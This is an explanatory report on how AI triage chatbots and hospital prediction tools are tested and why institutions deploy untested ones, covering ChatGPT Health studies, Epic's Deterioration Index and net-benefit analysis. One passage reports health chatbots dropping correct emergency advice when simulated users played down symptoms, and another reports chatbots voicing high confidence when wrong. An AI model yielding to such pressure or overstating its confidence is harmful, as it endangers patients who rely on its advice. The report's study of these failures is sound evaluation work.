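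Three physicians independently decided the right level for each vignette from clinical guidelines and their own expertise, and they agreed closely. For 30 vignettes they settled on a single correct level, and for the other 30 they accepted either of two adjacent levels. These are the results for the vignettes with one correct answer:

| Correct level | Responses | Not urgent enough | Correct | Too urgent |
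|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | – | 35.2% | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 6.2% | 93.0% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 1.2% | 76.9% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 51.6% | 48.4% | – |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 33 of its 64 responses to emergencies, each time by recommending a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. For patients who could have stayed at home, it over-triaged in 83 of 128 responses, mostly by one level, and never sent them to an emergency department.

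The 64 emergency responses cover only two illnesses, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The team also tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta), and ChatGPT Health missed none of them in 128 responses. Over all six illnesses it missed 33 of 192, or 17%. The 52% figure is therefore better evidence of a specific weakness with patients who are getting worse but are not yet in obvious danger, and a poor estimate of how often the product misses emergencies in general. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that such extremes of urgency may be under-represented in the training data. If so, even very broad training can leave gaps where errors are most harmful.

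More information did not always improve ChatGPT Health's triage. Adding vital signs, test results and other findings raised accuracy across the clear cases from 55% to 78%. But the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* shows that ChatGPT Health missed 5 of the 16 ketoacidosis cases that included laboratory results and none of the 16 described by symptoms alone. In some of the five missed cases, its explanation listed the patient's normal potassium and kidney values as reassuring.

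The outside opinions came from friends or relatives, who either played the illness down or raised a false alarm. In the borderline vignettes, the recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 responses with such a comment and in 8 of 240 without one. Just over half of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. However, 30 of the 32 shifts that followed a comment stayed within the range the physicians had accepted, and comments did not significantly affect under-triage in the clear cases. There is good evidence, then, that these comments make the advice less stable, but the evidence that they make it dangerous is weak.

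A banner offering a crisis line also appeared inconsistently. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms and in none of the 16 when the message included normal blood test results. A hospital that had tested the banner only with the first message would have had no reason to expect it to fail with the second.

### OpenAI's objection and an attempt to replicate the result

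An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company said it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for a single recommendation from a single message. It also said that only a limited number of users had access while it worked on safety and reliability, but Ramaswamy and colleagues describe the product as having reached millions.

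The objection about format has merit, because the researchers' prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to pick a level even if it would normally ask a question first. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that open conversation might produce more hedged advice, but argue that performance is unlikely to be better in practice because real patients give less complete information than the vignettes did.

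Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the format matters in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They ran the same 60 vignettes, without the added comments or obstacles, through six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With the original prompt, the models under-triaged in 8 of 48 responses to emergencies (17%), all for the asthma patient without measurements. Under-triage rose to 50% when the team rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely. It was 21% when the models had to answer the same rewritten cases with a single letter.

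Many of the free answers were conditional. For the ketoacidosis patient without laboratory results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones at once, seeing someone the same day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't measure them. The language models that graded the answers often scored this as a recommendation to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A physician who reviewed a sample of answers rated 20 of 23 as safe and disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department immediately.

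The team did not test ChatGPT Health itself, which had missed one of the four matching emergency vignettes. They also collected new answers in each format, so they cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in its scoring. But the measured miss rate varied between 17% and 50% depending on the format, so it cannot be treated as a fixed property of a model. An advice line that lets a chatbot write freely is using a different system from one that makes it pick a category, and a test of either is weak evidence for the other.

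Neither study tested the conversations that OpenAI says it designed the product for. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested conversations with other products and found a different danger. The team used three health chatbots already in use on WhatsApp: one screens people in India for a breathing-exercise programme, one helps teachers and parents in South Africa recognise hearing loss in children, and one coaches women in Kenya on diabetes and lifestyle. They ran each chatbot on a general-purpose model (ChatGPT or Claude) and on MedGemma, an open model with medical training. Another language model simulated users in conversations of up to ten turns, and local experts checked that its messages resembled those of real users.

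The chatbots identified emergencies in the first turns, but they sometimes withdrew their advice when the simulated user played down the symptoms without adding new medical facts. One agreed that a mother could wait until morning to take her child to a clinic, although the child had an ear infection and had just developed a bad headache and sensitivity to light. Another accepted that reduced fetal movement at 32 weeks of pregnancy "can be normal" because the user thought babies sleep a lot. General-purpose and medical models both did this.

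The researchers told the simulated users to push back, so the experiment shows that a longer conversation can undo correct advice but not how often this happens with real patients. The lead authors also work for UserTrace, the company behind the testing tool. Even so, the result weakens the assumption that follow-up questions would only improve on a single-message score. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite a randomised study by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, as evidence that real people under-report symptoms and misapply even correct advice.

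### Tests of other and newer models

The version of ChatGPT Health in the January study ran on a small model from the GPT-5 family. Larger and later models have done better on written descriptions of emergencies, but they were tested on different cases.

In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave 15 chatbots 112 psychiatric vignettes at four levels of urgency. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency responses, or 5.5%, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 1.8 to 15.9%. Of all 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent, and the chatbots chose the right level for only about 20% of patients who needed an assessment within a week. For a service that is short of psychiatrists, this over-triage might be a bigger problem than the under-triaged emergencies.

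The chatbots' stated confidence did not indicate when they were wrong. They rated their confidence as high in 96% of the responses that included a rating, and in all 23 of the missed emergencies. In the four model families where the team could compare an older chatbot with a newer one, the newer one's overall accuracy was higher in two and lower in two. Sensitivity for emergencies changed by at most about seven percentage points, or two of the 28 emergency vignettes. An institution that has tested one version therefore can't assume that an update will perform at least as well.

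In August 2026, Cai, Bi and colleagues tested six chatbots in Chinese, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 (*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*). They submitted 50 vignettes about conditions such as a twisted testicle or a blocked bladder three times each and let the chatbots answer freely. Sensitivity for emergencies ranged from 93 to 100%, but two urologists found that 28 of the 900 responses (3.1%) contained an error that could cause delay or harm. Each chatbot also gave some vignettes different triage levels on different attempts. Depending on the chatbot, 78 to 96% of vignettes received the same level all three times.

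Half of those vignettes were emergencies, a much higher share than most advice lines would see. GPT-5.6 Sol had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 96%, so its positive predictive value in the test was about 96%. If 5% of users had an emergency, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 50 correct referrals and 38 unnecessary ones per 1,000 users, a positive predictive value of 57%.

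Both studies also supplied the relevant facts in a single message. They show that current models recognise most emergencies when someone describes them well. Weilnhammer and colleagues want the next tests to examine whether chatbots can draw out those facts through conversation, as they would need to do with a frightened caller.

### Models adapted to one task

Foundation models are models trained on wide-ranging data for later reuse, and language models are one kind. An institution can adapt a general model to a single task, which gives the model a bounded, testable use.

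The best count of how often researchers carry out such tests comes from medical imaging. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted foundation models to tasks such as diagnosing disease from scans or outlining tumours. Only 173 (24.5%) had confirmed independent external validation, meaning a test on data separate from the development source. Ten (1.4%) reported evidence on calibration or on how uncertain the model's predictions were. Of the 322 formally published studies that made controlled comparisons, 97 (30.1%) included an externally validated model.

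These figures concern models for images, so the rates for language models may differ. The three reviewers also divided the studies instead of each checking every one, so some may be misclassified, but that is unlikely to explain a calibration figure as low as 1.4%. Without evidence of calibration, a hospital can't tell whether a model's risk estimates are sound enough to correct when prevalence changes.

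Phuntsho and colleagues also found that retraining the whole model, retraining a small part of it and leaving it unchanged each did well in some settings and badly in others. A hospital therefore has to test whichever method it chooses, even one with a good reputation.

### Emergency services

Ambulance services appear to be at an earlier stage than the public. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 25 ambulance clinicians across the United States, describes AI use in their field as limited. Crews and dispatchers already depend on dispatch software, in-vehicle data terminals, radios, electronic patient records and apps that display treatment protocols. The paper presents language models for triage and dispatch mainly as systems researchers have explored, alongside tools that answer clinical questions from the medical literature.

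The clinicians worried about legal liability, privacy, reliability, loss of professional judgement and extra work, and about whether AI could take account of the scene around a patient. Interviews can identify conditions that a test on written vignettes leaves out, though they can't establish how well a tool would perform. A crew gathers information from the patient, bystanders, monitors and the radio at the same time, and each member has to know what the others know. Hou and colleagues also cite experiments in which people relied more on an AI suggestion when they had little time to look at the situation before receiving it.

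The three WhatsApp chatbots, by contrast, are already in use. None is an emergency service, but people mention alarming symptoms to them in the middle of conversations about something else. In one simulated exchange, a woman 30 weeks pregnant told the diabetes coach about a headache and blurred vision, possible signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. With one sentence, the patient began using the coach for emergency triage, though nobody at the clinic had planned this. The operator therefore needs evidence about how a chatbot handles emergencies even if it offers the chatbot only for advice on diet and exercise.

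## Why do institutions use tools they have not tested?

In March 2020, the University of Michigan's health system had about 1,000 beds and forecast three times as many patients even in the best case. It prepared a field hospital at an indoor running track for stable patients and needed a way to decide whom to send there. Reuter's *In scramble to respond to Covid-19, hospitals turned to models* reports that two weeks before the planned opening, Michigan chose Epic's Deterioration Index to flag patients who might get worse. No peer-reviewed research showed how well the index worked. Karandeep Singh, who chaired the system's clinical intelligence committee, said "we had to go with the score we had."

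This is direct evidence of a motive, because someone involved in the decision explained it. The evidence for some other pressures, such as fear of blame, is much less direct.

### The case for not waiting

By late April 2020, dozens of American hospitals were applying the index to COVID-19 patients, STAT reported in *Hospitals use AI to predict Covid-19 patient decline, before knowing it works* (2020). Normally they would first have tested it on hundreds of patients, refined it and adjusted their care practices. Physicians said they couldn't wait for a process that can take months to years, according to KFF Health News' *'Err On The Side Of Patient Care'*. They had little experience of the disease and no effective treatment for it, but early warning could help them have an intensive care bed or a ventilator ready.

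Mark Pierce, the chief medical informatics officer at Parkview Health in Indiana and Ohio, told STAT that nobody had enough cases for a statistically valid test. He thought hospitals should do their best with the numbers they had and "err on the side of patient care."

A hospital that insists on a thorough test may not finish it until the wave of cases has passed, as Stanford's experience suggests. Reuter reports that Stanford built its own risk model, tested it on past data from 159 COVID-19 patients and checked it with a health system in Salt Lake City. This took several months, and Stanford then shelved the model because cases had fallen.

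But the harm caused by waiting is not evidence that the tool would reduce it. If low scores lead nurses to check some patients less often, the more cautious choice could be to leave the score off. Eric Topol of the Scripps Research Translational Institute called the use of Epic's tool before validation "pandemic exceptionalism" in KFF Health News' *Coronavirus Tests The Value Of Artificial Intelligence In Medicine*.

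Michigan was more cautious than Singh's remark suggests. It tested the index on its own patients during the first wave, and Singh told Reuter that even the 90% reliability of low scores was not enough to base a decision on. His team would have considered using the low scores if patients had far outnumbered beds, but that never happened.

UC San Francisco Health, Duke Health and Dignity Health, by contrast, told Reuter that they had used no risk-prediction models or other machine learning in their pandemic response. A large public hospital in Los Angeles avoided predictive models even during its winter surge. Erich Huang, Duke's chief officer for data quality, doubted that a model suited to one month's conditions would still work the next month. Of the 80 hospitals that Reuter's outlet contacted in early 2021, only 26 replied, and 12 of those had used machine learning or automated decision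 systems. Too few replied to show how common either choice was, but the replies do show that hospitals had a choice.

### Tools that are already installed

*Stanford tests EHR tool*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Stanford began with Epic's index because it was already integrated with the hospital's record system. Before the pandemic, Stanford had been working to validate the index on its general inpatients. A hospital in that position can start acting on the index's scores without buying anything or building a new data connection.

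The fact that the tool was already installed helps explain why hospitals chose it, but is a weaker explanation for why some skipped the test. Stanford already had the index, yet Fortune (2020) reported in late July that its triage system had still to debut. The San Francisco area had not had the expected surge, so Stanford had too few patients for a proper test and less pressure to use the system without one.

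Recent surveys suggest that the record vendor strongly influences what hospitals use in ordinary times too. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 80% of US hospitals with predictive AI used models from their record vendor in 2024. Among customers of the market-leading vendor, 90% used predictive AI, compared with 50% of other vendors' customers. Size and money may explain some of that gap, since 96% of large hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 59% of small ones. Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and only about half of those surveyed responded.

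Hospitals have installed predictive models faster than they have tested them. Healthcare Dive reports on a *Health Affairs* study that found 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested their accuracy on local data. Hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to have done so. A poorer hospital may therefore receive a model with its record software but lack the staff to check it.

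### Vendor promotion

On 22 April 2020, Epic's post *Artificial Intelligence Triggers Fast, Lifesaving Care for COVID-19 Patients* quoted a physician at a customer hospital as saying the index was "helping save lives." Epic wrote in the same post that it had enlisted Stanford and others to validate the index for COVID-19, and that many organisations had already finished. Two days later, STAT quoted Singh as saying that nobody yet knew whether the index saved lives, because finding out would take a trial.

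In a post on 18 May, Epic reported that 21 organisations were using the index for more than 16,000 COVID-19 patients, and that a study from six health systems showed it effectively identified those who might decline. Epic also reported that three-quarters of patients at Parkview with a score in the "middle zone" eventually went to intensive care, and that in more than 40% of cases where a patient there needed a ventilator, the index had shown a high risk over three hours ahead. In the remaining cases, up to 60%, the index gave a shorter warning or none.

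STAT had reported that Parkview's first figure came from an analysis of nearly 100 cases. Suppose 40 of them were in the middle zone, between 38 and 55, and 30 of those went to intensive care. With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be from about 60% to 86%.

In early results from about 200 patients at Michigan, Singh's team found the index most useful for the roughly one-fifth with the highest or lowest scores. In the middle range, some patients' scores went up and down for days before they suddenly needed intensive care, while others with similar scores never did. Parkview was using scores in that range to help decide whom to monitor more closely and whom to transfer to a larger hospital.

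Epic's May post quoted Pierce on doing the best you can and erring on the side of patient care. It left out the first half of his statement, that nobody had the numbers for a valid test. *Hospitals tap Epic AI tool to identify COVID-19 patients*, in Becker's Hospital Review, had printed both halves. Epic also told KFF Health News that the index had been "validated" with data from more than 16,000 patients at 21 organisations. The May post gave the same figures for patients on whom hospitals were using the index. Some of that use may also have been validation, since Epic had released an update that helped customers measure the index's performance, but using a tool to treat patients is different from testing it.

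Epic had a reason for its confidence. Seth Hain, who led its research and development, told STAT that the company had checked whether COVID-19 looked similar to other respiratory illnesses "from a machine learning perspective" and found that it did. Michigan later found that the index ranked COVID-19 patients about as well as it ranked other patients, which partly supports his claim. The posts are direct evidence that Epic promoted the index before there was independent evidence for it. It is reasonable to infer that they persuaded hospitals to adopt it, but they don't show this directly.

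### Staff shortages

When an institution is short of staff, it may use a tool that normally assists people to replace them. YouTube normally uses machine learning to find videos that may break its rules and human reviewers to judge them. Each quarter, the reviewers decide that millions of flagged videos can stay up. In March 2020, with reviewers staying at home, YouTube announced that software would temporarily start removing some videos without human review. The software was still looking for the same things, but its flag was now enough to remove those videos.

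Google knew that relying more on automated systems to moderate videos would cause errors. Its *Actions to reduce the need for people to come into our offices* warned that these systems were not always as accurate as human reviewers and might remove permitted videos. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* later explained that the company chose to remove more videos and accept more mistakes, especially for violent extremism and child safety. Removing only what its remaining reviewers had time to check would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos up.

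Tubefilter (2020) gives the totals for removals, and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* those for appeals:

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appeals that succeeded | about 25% | about 50% |
| Videos reinstated | about 40,000 | 161,000 |

YouTube's removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that software found 95% of the problematic videos removed at first detection, but this figure doesn't show how many of them a person also checked.

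Creators appealed just under 3% of removals in both quarters, but the share of appeals that succeeded doubled from the first to the second. This suggests that the removals became less accurate, unless the kind of creator who appealed also changed. The 161,000 reinstated videos are the minimum number of mistakes. If one in ten of the removals that nobody appealed was also wrong, YouTube wrongly removed another 1.1 million videos.

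YouTube reduced the effect by assigning more people to appeals and by generally not issuing strikes, its formal penalties, for videos removed without review. In September its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the *Financial Times* that more reviewers were coming back, according to Tubefilter. He said machines could not be as precise as people, and that trained reviewers mattered most for nuanced decisions about subjects such as hate speech and medical misinformation.

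Hospitals also had too few nurses. The Cleveland Clinic at first let anyone who tested positive for COVID-19 join its home-monitoring programme, and the staff who ran it were soon overwhelmed. It then used a risk calculator to choose which patients they would contact daily. Unlike Epic's index, the calculator was made for COVID-19, but the clinic was under similar pressure to use a score.

### A shortage of tested tools

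An institution that wants a properly tested tool for a disaster may not find one. *AI in Disaster Medicine* (2026) reviewed 168 studies published up to January 2026, on subjects including pandemics, rescue work and mass casualties. Thirteen (7.7%) reported validation on external data or real cases, and two (1.2%) reported prospective or real-world validation, which means testing the system on events as they happened. Fifty-seven studies reported only internal validation, 31 used simulations, and 34 reported no validation.

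Even the count of two may be too high. The review cites a feasibility study of a drone for major incidents and a qualitative study of a system for locating and documenting casualties. Judging by their titles, neither study tested the accuracy of a model's predictions.

The systems also fit poorly into emergency work. Many handle one step, such as triage or forecasting a surge, without connecting ambulances, hospitals and public health agencies. Only 15 of the 168 studies covered applied or operational systems. The review includes only English-language publications and counts studies rather than tools in use, so it would miss a hospital's unpublished test of its own software.

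Hospitals also had simple point scores such as NEWS, so a lack of alternatives can't fully explain why they used Epic's index. But working out a point score by hand takes a nurse's time, whereas the index updated automatically.

### Uneven blame

Institutions may also use untested tools because people notice inaction more easily than a tool's mistakes. If a patient dies on a ward where an available warning score was switched off, the family can ask why it was off, but if the score was on and stayed low, the death looks like any other sudden decline. At Michigan, it took a study of hundreds of hospitalisations to show how many patients the index missed, because no single case could show that.

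The idea that fear of blame leads institutions to use untested tools is mostly inference. None of the clinicians STAT and Reuter quote said it influenced them. The closest comment came from Varoon Mathur, then a fellow at New York University's AI Now Institute, who told Reuter he worried that hospitals might shift responsibility for hard decisions onto algorithms.

Shared oversight could make it harder to assign blame. In the survey by Chang and colleagues, 74% of hospitals with predictive AI said that several bodies were accountable for evaluating it, and a quarter named four. Chang and colleagues compare this to good practice in finance, where separate teams check each other's work. Sharing the work could also let each body assume that another had tested the tool.

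Fear of blame can also discourage the use of AI. The ambulance clinicians Hou and colleagues interviewed worried about legal liability if they relied on it. In the prison case, sending home someone who then committed a violent crime would probably have been the more visible mistake, which gave officials a reason to prefer a strict cutoff.

### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the phrase "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, although the design did not allow for such damage. Engineers and managers gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk, because each safe return made the next departure from the original standard easier to justify.

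Institutions can easily mistake a short run of luck for evidence of safety. If a practice has a 2% chance of causing a disaster each time, the chance of getting through 20 uses without one is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. A clean record is even less informative for a prediction tool, because its failures are often hard to see.

UC San Diego spent 18 months developing software that marks possible pneumonia on chest X-rays, then rolled it out in two weeks. In 2020, after the software had processed more than 6,000 X-rays, the chief information officer told KFF Health News that "we're not seeing any unintended consequences." The hospital had not yet published any data on the rollout, although doctors reported that the software influenced their decisions about a third of the time.

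One hurried rollout isn't enough to show normalisation, however. A researcher would have to follow an institution through several tools and find that it required less evidence each time. Chang and colleagues found the opposite national trend in ordinary times, with the share of hospitals evaluating all or most of their models for accuracy rising from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. Vaughan's theory is therefore a plausible warning about repeated emergency use, but nobody has shown that it explains what hospitals did with the index.

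### Why temporary uses persist

A tool adopted for an emergency can stay in use after the emergency ends. UMass Memorial Health's *Risk Assessment Algorithm Predicts Level of Care Patients will Need* describes algorithms that staff developed for a COVID-19 field hospital and then expanded for use in radiology, gastroenterology, chronic disease management and acute care at home. UMass Memorial presents the expansion as a success, and it may be one, but results from a field hospital are weak evidence that the algorithms work in gastroenterology, where the patients, outcomes and decisions are different.

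Hospitals also kept using Epic's index. About a year after they rushed to use it, two physicians wrote in Undark's *Amid a Pandemic, a Health Care Algorithm Shows Promise and Peril* that hundreds of hospitals, including their own, displayed the score prominently on every inpatient's chart. They knew of only two peer-reviewed studies of it. The much larger test by Byrd and colleagues did not appear until July 2023. By then, many young doctors had presumably never worked on a ward without the score.

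The reasons hospitals keep using these tools are easier to infer than to document. A hospital may have signed a contract for several years. Nurses get used to starting their rounds with the patients a tool ranks highest, and other software may come to depend on its score. A tool can also stay on because no one has decided to switch it off.

YouTube had advantages that a hospital may lack. It called the change temporary from the start, had experienced reviewers to bring back, and published a count of successful appeals every quarter. Michigan paused its sepsis alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. A tool that misses patients but raises few alarms is unlikely to cause such complaints, so staff may leave it on for years.

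## When is an untested tool better than the alternatives?

An institution can be right to use an untested tool even if its reasons are poor. The argument for emergency use has four premises: delay causes deaths, no tested tool exists, the untested tool probably beats current practice, and staff can catch its errors. All four are sometimes true, but in a crisis institutions can assert them more easily than they can check them.

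### The four premises

In *Pandemic Ethics and Status Quo Risk*, Chappell (2021) defends the premise about delay. In ordinary times people are fairly safe without a new treatment, so it can make sense to withhold it until researchers have tested it. A pandemic, he argues, "reverses the usual asymmetry of risk", because carrying on as before becomes the more dangerous course. In April 2021, for example, US agencies paused Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine "out of an abundance of caution" after early signs that about one recipient in a million had developed dangerous blood clots. Chappell replies that a pause is cautious only if it lowers the total risk, including the risk from the virus. He therefore puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to withhold the treatment.

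But delay causes deaths only if the delayed treatment works. Chappell is considering a vaccine whose general properties give scientists reason to expect few serious side effects and a decent chance of protection. A hospital seldom knows as much about how a risk score will perform on a new disease. A larger emergency increases both the benefit of a good score and the harm of one that sends nurses to the wrong patients.

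Even if no AI tool has been tested for the emergency, there may be other options. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (2026), a review of risk models for heart surgery, argues that even an accurate model is worth using only if it leads to better decisions than doctors would make with the existing score or a simple rule, such as treating everyone or no one. In March 2020, nobody had tested point scores such as NEWS on COVID-19 patients either, but staff could at least see how a patient's points added up.

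Current practice may well be poor enough for a mediocre tool to beat it. Tran summarises a survey in which 913 physicians judged whether the patients in eight written cases would benefit more from intensive care or a general ward. Physicians who read the same case barely agreed (their intraclass correlation was 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement). Only 14% of those approached took part, and they judged written cases rather than real patients, but disagreement on that scale means that many of the judgements were wrong, though it doesn't show that a score would be right.

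Plausible guesses about what will help are often wrong. Knowlson and Torgerson (2020), in *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*, note that the FDA authorised emergency use of hydroxychloroquine on little robust evidence. RECOVERY, a large British trial, then found it ineffective and probably harmful. According to *Benefit assessment of digital health applications* (2021), the trial also ruled out other plausible treatments, some of which had looked promising in large non-randomised studies.

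An institution may not know enough to say whether an untested tool is probably better than the alternatives. *Back to WHAT?* (Solbakk, Bentzen and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three conditions. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Under strict uncertainty they know only the possible outcomes, and under ignorance they don't know all of those. A hospital that applies an old score to its first patients with a new disease is under strict uncertainty at best. So is a doctor who judges those patients unaided, so uncertainty alone is not a reason to prefer the doctor.

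Staff can catch false alarms because someone checks the patient when an alarm goes off. Misses are harder to catch because a low score gives nurses no reason to check. At Michigan, the Deterioration Index alarm missed about three in five of the patients who got worse. The assumption that staff will catch errors is most plausible where they still examine everyone, which a short-staffed ward may be unable to do.

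### The case for keeping research standards

In April 2020, the ethicists Alex John London and Jonathan Kimmelman argued in *Science* that the pandemic did not justify lower research standards. According to the summary in *COVID-19 Treatments* (Simmons, 2020), they accepted that a crisis makes research harder, but argued that doctors still need to know whether a treatment works. They criticised many of the first studies as poorly designed or reported in a biased way, and warned that the many studies to follow would duplicate efforts and produce false positives by chance. Testing many risk scores would cause the same problems. If 20 hospitals each test a different useless score, with a 5% chance of a false positive in each test, the chance that at least one appears to work is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

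London and Kimmelman wanted sponsors to test several treatments side by side under a common protocol. They asked clinicians to avoid small uncontrolled studies and off-label use that might draw patients away from trials. They wanted health authorities to direct people towards good studies instead of recommending unproven treatments. They were writing about drugs and vaccines, but the early COVID-19 prediction models had much the same faults.

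One reply is that restricting access to a promising treatment also puts people at risk. Chappell would let people try experimental vaccines and have researchers learn from the results. But he concedes that careless emergency authorisations can undermine trials, and he would give priority to people willing to join one. Both sides therefore want emergency use to produce evidence, and they disagree mainly about access for people outside the trials.

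Another reply is that an institution can speed up its procedures without lowering its standards. *Adapting research ethics for global health crises* (2026) reviewed pandemic guidelines and found that they mostly kept the traditional principles but allowed online committee meetings and more flexible ways of obtaining consent. *The Ethical Obligation for Research During Public Health Emergencies* (Barosa, Jamrozik and Prasad, 2023) treats research in such a crisis as a duty.

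London and Kimmelman have the stronger case when an emergency lasts for months and affects many institutions, because a trial can then finish in time to help. A flood may be over in four days, so an agency has to compare the likely risks of using the tool and of going without it, as Chappell proposes, and record what happens for use in the next flood.

### Evaluating a tool while using it

RECOVERY showed how quickly a large trial can produce an answer. Knowlson and Torgerson report that it began recruiting nine days after its organisers submitted the protocol and enrolled 11,303 patients at 175 hospitals within 81 days. It randomly assigned patients to usual care or one of several drugs. The steroid dexamethasone cut deaths within 28 days from 41.4% to 29.1% among patients on ventilators, and from 26.2% to 22.0% among those who received oxygen without a ventilator.

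The organisers achieved this speed by asking little of hospital staff. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* (Buccheri, James and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-page leaflet for patients, 20 minutes of training for staff, and one-page forms at the start and end of each patient's participation. The organisers took most other information from national health records.

Even so, RECOVERY enrolled only about 10 to 15% of eligible patients. Knowlson and Torgerson estimate that with 50%, the dexamethasone result could have come out on 9 April 2020 instead of 16 June, saving about 2,880 more lives by mid-July. The April date is too early, because recruitment began on 19 March and the trial counted deaths over 28 days, so no patient would have completed that period by 9 April. But a result between those two dates would still have saved lives, so the harm from delay is a reason for enrolling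 more patients as well as for acting sooner.

Randomisation matters because comparing outcomes in users and non-users can mislead. Buccheri and colleagues describe how Swedish registry data suggested that drug-coated heart stents raised the risk of death. Their share of stent use in Sweden fell from about 60% in 2005 to 15% in 2007, but long-term randomised trials did not confirm the danger. Researchers later built a trial called TASTE into the same registry to test whether sucking out a clot before reopening a blocked heart artery saved lives. Doctors could randomise a patient within seconds. The trial enrolled 7,244 patients in under three years and found no effect on mortality, and Swedish hospitals largely stopped using the technique routinely.

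A hospital could introduce an AI alert in a similar way. Suppose it has twelve wards and can train the nurses of three wards each week. It draws lots for the order, and every ward has the alert by the fourth week. Until then, the hospital can compare wards that have the alert with wards still waiting for it in the same week. In a simple before-and-after comparison, any other improvement in treatment that arrived at the same time would look like an effect of the alert. Without the lottery, the keenest or best-staffed wards might go first and make the alert look better than it is.

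Randomising individual patients suits alerts less well than drugs, because the same nurse would look after patients with and without alerts, and time spent on one patient leaves less for the others. Randomising whole wards avoids most of this problem, but it usually needs more patients because those on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes.

Few hospitals could run such a trial alone. Suppose 26% of patients get worse without the alert, as at Michigan, and the alert reduces this to 20%. Even if patients were randomised individually, a trial would need about 770 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Michigan had 392 eligible hospitalisations in ten weeks. So several hospitals would have to introduce the same alert under a common plan, as London and Kimmelman recommended for drugs.

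### Net benefit

Before starting such a trial, an institution can use past cases to check whether acting on the tool's output looks better than following a simpler rule. The usual measure is net benefit, which counts true positives and subtracts false positives, weighted by how harmful they are.

The weight comes from the action threshold, p, which is the risk at which a decision-maker would be indifferent between acting and not acting. At that risk, the expected gain from treating a true case equals the expected harm of treating someone who didn't need it:

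p × gain = (1 − p) × harm.

The harm of a false positive, as a fraction of the gain from a true positive, is therefore p / (1 − p), the odds of the threshold risk. For n patients, as *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* (2026) sets out,

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × p / (1 − p).

A doctor who acts once the risk reaches 20% treats the harm of a false alarm as a quarter of the benefit of a true one. With a 10% threshold, the harm is treated as one-ninth of the benefit.

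The percentages in *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* imply about 41 true and 14 false alarms among Michigan's 392 patients, 103 of whom got worse. Rounding could put each count off by one, which wouldn't change the comparison. At a 20% threshold, the alarm's net benefit is

(41 − 14 × 0.25) / 392 ≈ 0.096.

That is equivalent to finding nearly ten true cases per 100 patients with no false alarms. Treating everyone as high risk would catch all 103 true cases but also produce 289 false positives. Treating no one as high risk always scores zero.

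| Action threshold | Weight of a false positive | Acting on the alarm | Treating everyone as high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1/9 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 20% | 1/4 | 0.096 | 0.078 |
| 30% | 3/7 | 0.089 | −0.053 |

Following the alarm is better than acting on every patient at a threshold of 20%, worse at 10%, and equal at about 18%. The alarm's accuracy is the same in every row, so the better choice depends on what acting involves. If it means an extra ten-minute visit from a nurse, the hospital might accept nine unnecessary visits to find one patient who will get worse, in which case it should visit everyone. For an ambulance transfer to a larger hospital, the threshold will be higher and the alarm may be useful. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, recommend plotting net benefit over a range of thresholds because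 people weigh these harms differently.

The table covers only one alarm setting. A lower setting might do better at the 10% threshold, so the index could still be useful there.

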